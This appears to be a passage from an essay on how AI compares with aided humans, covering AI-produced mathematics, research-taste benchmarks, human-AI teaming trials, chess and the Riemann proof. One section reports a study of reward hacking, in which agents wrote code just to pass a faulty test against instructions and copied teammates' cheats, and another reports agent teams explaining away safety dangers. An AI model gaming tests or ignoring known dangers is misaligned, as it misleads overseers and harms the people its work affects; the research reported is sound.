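Go suits this method because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always tell who won. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and science, because humanity also taught itself. But humanity had to learn from the real world, where feedback is slow and often ambiguous. How far the method extends probably depends on how quickly and reliably a computer can tell good answers from bad ones.

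Mathematics comes close to Go in this respect, because a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on millions of formal statements and then solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started with a language model trained on human text. Lean also provides no test of whether a theorem is worth proving. In many other fields, no program can reliably check whether an answer is right.

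### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That estimate presumably excludes the time spent on problems where the model made no progress.

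These problems allow a fairly direct comparison between AI and people with their tools. Mathematicians had libraries, computers and colleagues, and hadn't solved them. But some open problems attract very little attention, so the total of 372 doesn't measure how hard people had tried.

The Navier–Stokes problem is a better test, because experts had worked on it for decades and it carried a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that they can in three dimensions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began only a week before the announcement. It also describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, which make it harder to tell how much of the proof was the model's own work.

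OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs, so a computer can catch mistakes like this without anyone rereading every line.

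Understanding the results takes much longer than checking them by computer. If a specialist needed a week for each paper, reading all 722 would take about 15 working years. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI. Reading speed therefore still limits how quickly people can learn from the proofs, but an AI can use one proof to find the next without waiting for people to read it.

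### Choosing the next experiment

The mathematics model worked on problems that people had already stated, and it didn't have to wait for experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models on what they call *experimental research taste*, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them.

The study used eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. A human or AI researcher described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for every researcher, then wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total.

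The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted. The experts had preparation time, the research literature and a coding assistant, so this is an unusually good comparison with aided humans, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

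The main score compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Better taste matters because it reduces the time spent waiting for experiments as well as the time spent thinking. Suppose experiments take up half of a project. Instant thought would double the project's pace, but an AI that also needed 2.3 times less computing for its experiments would make the project about 4.6 times as fast. Extra thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed, as Yudkowsky assumes in his example. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, generally scored higher when it did more thinking. It scored 1.38 times higher still when it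 had to keep thinking between experiments, although that gain could be due to chance.

The models also had weaknesses. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It judged that 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent followed a standard recipe and 8 percent modified an existing method. It found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, but the experts' submissions didn't contain one either.

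Real research usually lacks the quick, accurate measure of progress that came with these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing whether a model can pick problems worth solving, which the similarly named TasteVal doesn't test. TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI-safety research and tests whether a model prefers the same ones as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. The best model it tested, Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and guessing would score 50. Models may therefore be better at running a research project than at choosing one. But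 TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

### Do AI agents build a culture of their own?

An AI can inherit human culture without adding to it. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so agents have to store what they learn together outside the model, such as in shared files. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world that tests what agents do with this kind of external memory. Language-model agents have to find food, and can talk, reproduce and write texts. They have limited lifespans, but their texts remain for others to read and change. One agent wrote that these texts preserve what the simulated world does not.

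The agents developed norms of cooperation, divided work and tried to set up forms of government. They also built new texts on older ones, as people do in cumulative culture. But the models had already learned about laws and cooperation from human writing, so they may have re-created human institutions instead of inventing their own. Longer chains of texts also don't show that the agents improved at anything.

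Habits, including bad ones, can spread among agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent did so anyway. When they worked in teams, 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in the shared record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

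Henrich's model of human culture assumes that learners copy the most successful person, but the AI agents in one experiment also copied failures. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The habit of cheating carried over less well through written notes than within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39 percent. Useful habits might fade in the same way.

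Models also differ from one another. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But copies of one model tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a large population of them may lack the variety of opinion that Levy thinks helps groups reason.

### Teams in which nobody takes charge

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents can also reproduce a familiar problem of human organisations. They asked for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent wrote it, and in others a manager and eight coders, all using the same model, divided the work.

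The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between meeting the detection target and staying within the cost limit.

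Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 points for the two least capable. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the problem doesn't consistently grow or shrink as models improve.

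Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore or explain away dangers they noticed. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues got the best results when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program and put one coder in charge of meeting them.

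An AI that can do the whole job alone avoids this kind of failure, as the single agents largely did. On projects too big for one agent, AI teams will face some of the same coordination problems as human teams. But once developers find an arrangement that works, they can copy it to every team at once, whereas a navy has to train each new crew.

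## Whether AI is one more tool or replaces the tool user

Ted Chiang counts computers among humanity's cognitive technologies. If AI is another such technology, every improvement in AI also makes the people who use it more capable, and they need never fall far behind AI itself. But if AI can do what the tool user used to do, a person may add nothing to an AI that has tools.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

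*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and are not developing into agents. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

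Like print and internet search, AI models give people access to what others have written. Models also reorganise it, which Farrell and colleagues compare to what markets and bureaucracies do. A price condenses a huge number of facts about production costs and demand, so buyers can act without knowing those facts, but it leaves out things such as the harm done by carbon emissions. A model similarly condenses an enormous body of text and loses detail.

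In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi extend the argument. They draw on Herbert Simon, who thought people build large institutions because one person can process so little information. On this view, institutions are social technologies that exist because of brain limits, and language models are the latest of them.

A chatbot's apparent personality is weak evidence against this view, because people also talk about markets and states as if they had wishes. AI could still be important under this view, since Farrell and colleagues think print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

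They also argue that cultural technologies depend on people who can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They accept that an artificial system could do these things one day. But in March 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from it, and that making language models bigger wouldn't get them there.

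This part of the argument has become weaker. A model that only learns the patterns in human text should do worst on problems unlike anything in that text, but developers now also reward models for answers that pass a check, whether or not anyone has written anything similar. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an independent source of new ideas and gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

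A model can be a cultural technology and an agent at the same time. Guilbeault and colleagues accept a "mild tension" between using AI as an instrument for studying culture and treating it as a new actor that changes culture. So we can't determine how much of the work still needs a person by classifying a model as one or the other.

### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

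In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to study how to shorten such delays.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he expects AI to amplify what people can do. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that this outcome is partly a choice, because developers could put more effort into systems that work well with people and less into systems that replace them.

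Most of this concerns how fast AI will change society. It could all be true even if AI thought far better than any aided human, because slow trials and cautious organisations would still hold it back, as Amdahl's law implies. Kapoor and colleagues' claim about research bears most directly on headroom. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced when attempting open-ended research, and they see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and tasks without them.

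The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the disagreement is entirely about whether AI can learn to do everything people do. A company that wants to automate a task can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This is plausible for common tasks but less promising for rare decisions, such as which scientific problem to spend ten years on, because few recordings exist and nobody knows for years whether the decision was right.

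### What earlier tools left to people

Someone using a book, an abacus or a spreadsheet has to choose a goal, break the problem into steps and judge the result. AI agents now do part of this. An agent asked to find out why a program is slow can decide what to measure, write and run tests, discard its first explanation and try another. The user chose the goal but may not have chosen any of the steps.

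Defenders of the tool view can reply that bureaucracies have always done this, since a ministry sets targets, divides the work and inspects the results without any single official doing all three. But each part is still done by some official. Shalizi made a similar point about Edwin Hutchins's navigators, objecting that all the thinking on the ship still seemed to happen in somebody's head. By that standard, an AI agent differs from a bureaucracy because it can complete many steps in a row that no person has thought through.

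How much people still contribute is something researchers can measure. They need to compare a person with the usual tools, the AI alone, and the two together:

| Does adding the AI improve on the person? | Does adding the person improve on the AI? | Meaning for that task |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both contribute |
| Yes | No | The AI can replace the tool user |
| No | Yes | The person would do as well without the AI |
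| No | No | Working together brings no benefit |

A person can know things the AI doesn't and still make its results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 75 right, and both are wrong about the same five patients. They disagree about 25 patients, and the AI is right about 20 of them and the doctor about five.

If the pair always knew whom to believe, they would get 95 right. If the doctor settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, they would average 82.5, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor has to recognise most of its mistakes while rarely overruling it when it is right. For example, the pair would get 91 right if the doctor insisted in four of the five cases where only the doctor is right and gave way in 17 of the 20 where only the AI is right.

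The comparison can show whether people help to solve a problem, but not whether they are needed to decide which problem to solve, because whoever designs the trial has already chosen it. The comparison also needs to count time and money. A one-point gain may be worth an hour of a doctor's time for a cancer diagnosis, but not an hour of someone's time for sorting email.

### What the trials found

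In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. Most of the experiments involved choosing between given options. In the few that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, combinations of people and AI did somewhat better, though that gain could be due to chance.

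The table shows two tasks from that analysis and two later trials in medicine. The figures are percentages, either for accuracy or for a diagnostic reasoning score.

| Task | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Diagnosing written cases (2024) | 74 | 92 | 76 |
| Diagnosing written cases (2025) | 75 | 90 | 82 to 85 |

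Ethan Goh and colleagues ran a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors. All of them already had tools, because they could use their normal reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 did much better by itself. The doctors may have treated it as a search engine, or kept to their own first ideas when it disagreed.

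A better way of working together closed much of the gap. In the 2025 trial of 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. This raised the clinicians' scores by 7 to 10 points, but on these cases they still did no better than the AI alone.

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's job, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested AI in routine breast-cancer screening. The AI sorted X-rays by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists working with it found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows that AI helped the radiologists but not whether they were needed.

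In forecasting, people and AI both seem to contribute. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a language model to consult, and those with the more capable models forecast 24 to 28 percent more accurately than a control group with a weaker one. In 2025 a team at the investment firm Bridgewater compared its AI forecaster with the prices on busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The markets were more accurate than the AI, but an average of the two was more accurate than either. Some traders presumably use AI, so market prices aren't a purely human forecast. Models have improved since then, and a better AI forecaster might gain less from the markets.

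The nonprofit evaluator METR ran a trial in two rounds to measure whether AI speeds up programmers, but neither round tested AI working alone. In the first, in early 2025, sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In the later round, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the true effect could have been anything from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. By then many developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

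### Chess teams, 1998 to 2017

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing together. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in quick games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines probably removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, although six games are too few to be sure.

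In 2005 an online chess tournament let anyone enter with any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which program to trust in which kind of position and where to make it look deeper. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

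In chess, people could still improve on computers' play for years after computers had overtaken them. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, teams of people and computers won 53 games at a 2014 tournament, while computers playing alone won 42. But in 2017, a program playing alone won the year's main tournament open to both, and the best team came third. That December, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had learned chess by playing against itself and beaten the leading program, Stockfish, without losing any of their 100 games.

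Correspondence chess players, who have days for each move, are allowed to use computers. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, which leaves players little room to show skill beyond the computer's.

These tournaments weren't controlled experiments, because the entrants had different hardware and put in different amounts of effort. Still, they suggest that people's contribution lasted almost 20 years after Deep Blue and then nearly disappeared. The amateurs were skilled at directing the programs, and better programs eventually made that skill unnecessary. But chess has a fixed goal, and every game has a clear result. AI may take longer to replace people, or never do so, where people disagree about what counts as success.

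### Who steers research at AI companies

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that within a year or two the leading AI companies would have "workforces" of tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Two of those companies have since published figures on how much of their research AI directs.

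In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may miss what a supervisor contributed in a conversation or by choosing the project.

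Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview that The News International reported in November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

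The two figures are compatible. If Claude leads a project and a person supervises it, Google's method might well count the resulting code among the 88 percent. Code changes also vary in size, so the other 12 percent could be trivial corrections or could include some of the largest pieces of work.

Both figures are the companies' own measurements, and neither comes from a trial. A share of the work also doesn't measure how much worse the research would be without people. A person might make only one decision in a hundred, but if that decision is which model to build next, most of the project's value may depend on it.

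### How a mathematician and Claude divided the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows one project in more detail. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never off by much more than √*x*. For example, the formula gives 78,627 primes up to a million, and the true count is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below √*x*, which is 1,000.

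Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement about how he and Claude worked. Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar result in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same points. Repeated zeros are easy to detect by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

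Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the setting in which to try them on the real one. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One was to replace the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain needed √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*.

| Part of the work | Who did it, mainly according to Alpöge |
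|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, who had hoped to work on it since he was a student |
| Choosing the approach | Alpöge, building on work with Claude |
| Carrying the approach through | Increasingly Claude, which "far outpaced me near the finish line" |
| Writing it in Lean | Alpöge and Claude |
| Checking it | Proof-checking programs, run by many other people |

Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the last stage took about six weeks. One company's AI therefore supplied a starting point for a mathematician working with another company's AI.

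The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. It reports that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. People organised this work and vouched for the statement, but relied on machines to judge the reasoning.

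On the two-part test, adding Claude clearly helped Alpöge, since generations of mathematicians with good libraries and computers had failed to find a proof. Whether adding Alpöge helped Claude is harder to tell, because nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem and the same six weeks without him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. This suggests that guidance still mattered for the hardest problem, although it may only have made the proof come sooner. Another reason for caution is that the account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

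AI now also helps judge human mathematics. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a 940-page draft of Alessandro Masullo's attempt at the same problem also appeared online. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

### Can people learn what AI finds?

Alpöge released only the code because written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 50 years to finish.

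The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that this one is not. They are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. But the code does establish that the hypothesis is true, whether or not we call it a proof, and other researchers can now rely on it. Understanding may also come later, since Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously and intends to work on explaining it. Mathematicians are keen to try. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, from Plus Maths, describes a talk about it in Cambridge that almost overfilled the lecture theatre.

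Go players have had much longer to learn from AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of play had improved little for decades, but rose clearly after AlphaGo's victories. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but the timing makes other explanations less likely.

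Learning from AI hasn't let Go professionals catch up with it. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, after giving him a two-stone head start. But people can also learn an AI's weaknesses. Researchers trained a program to find flaws in a leading Go program, and in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine used the trick it had found to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. So a person who knows an AI's weakness can occasionally add something, even where the AI is far stronger.

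Go players had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only those that rarely appeared in human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples.

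Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players, a few dozen positions each and no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or luck. The grandmasters learned from examples rather than an explanation in words, so it isn't clear that they understood the concepts as AlphaZero used them.

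Schut and colleagues also kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn, which excluded those least likely to be teachable. Their experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but it can't show how many of the rest people couldn't learn.
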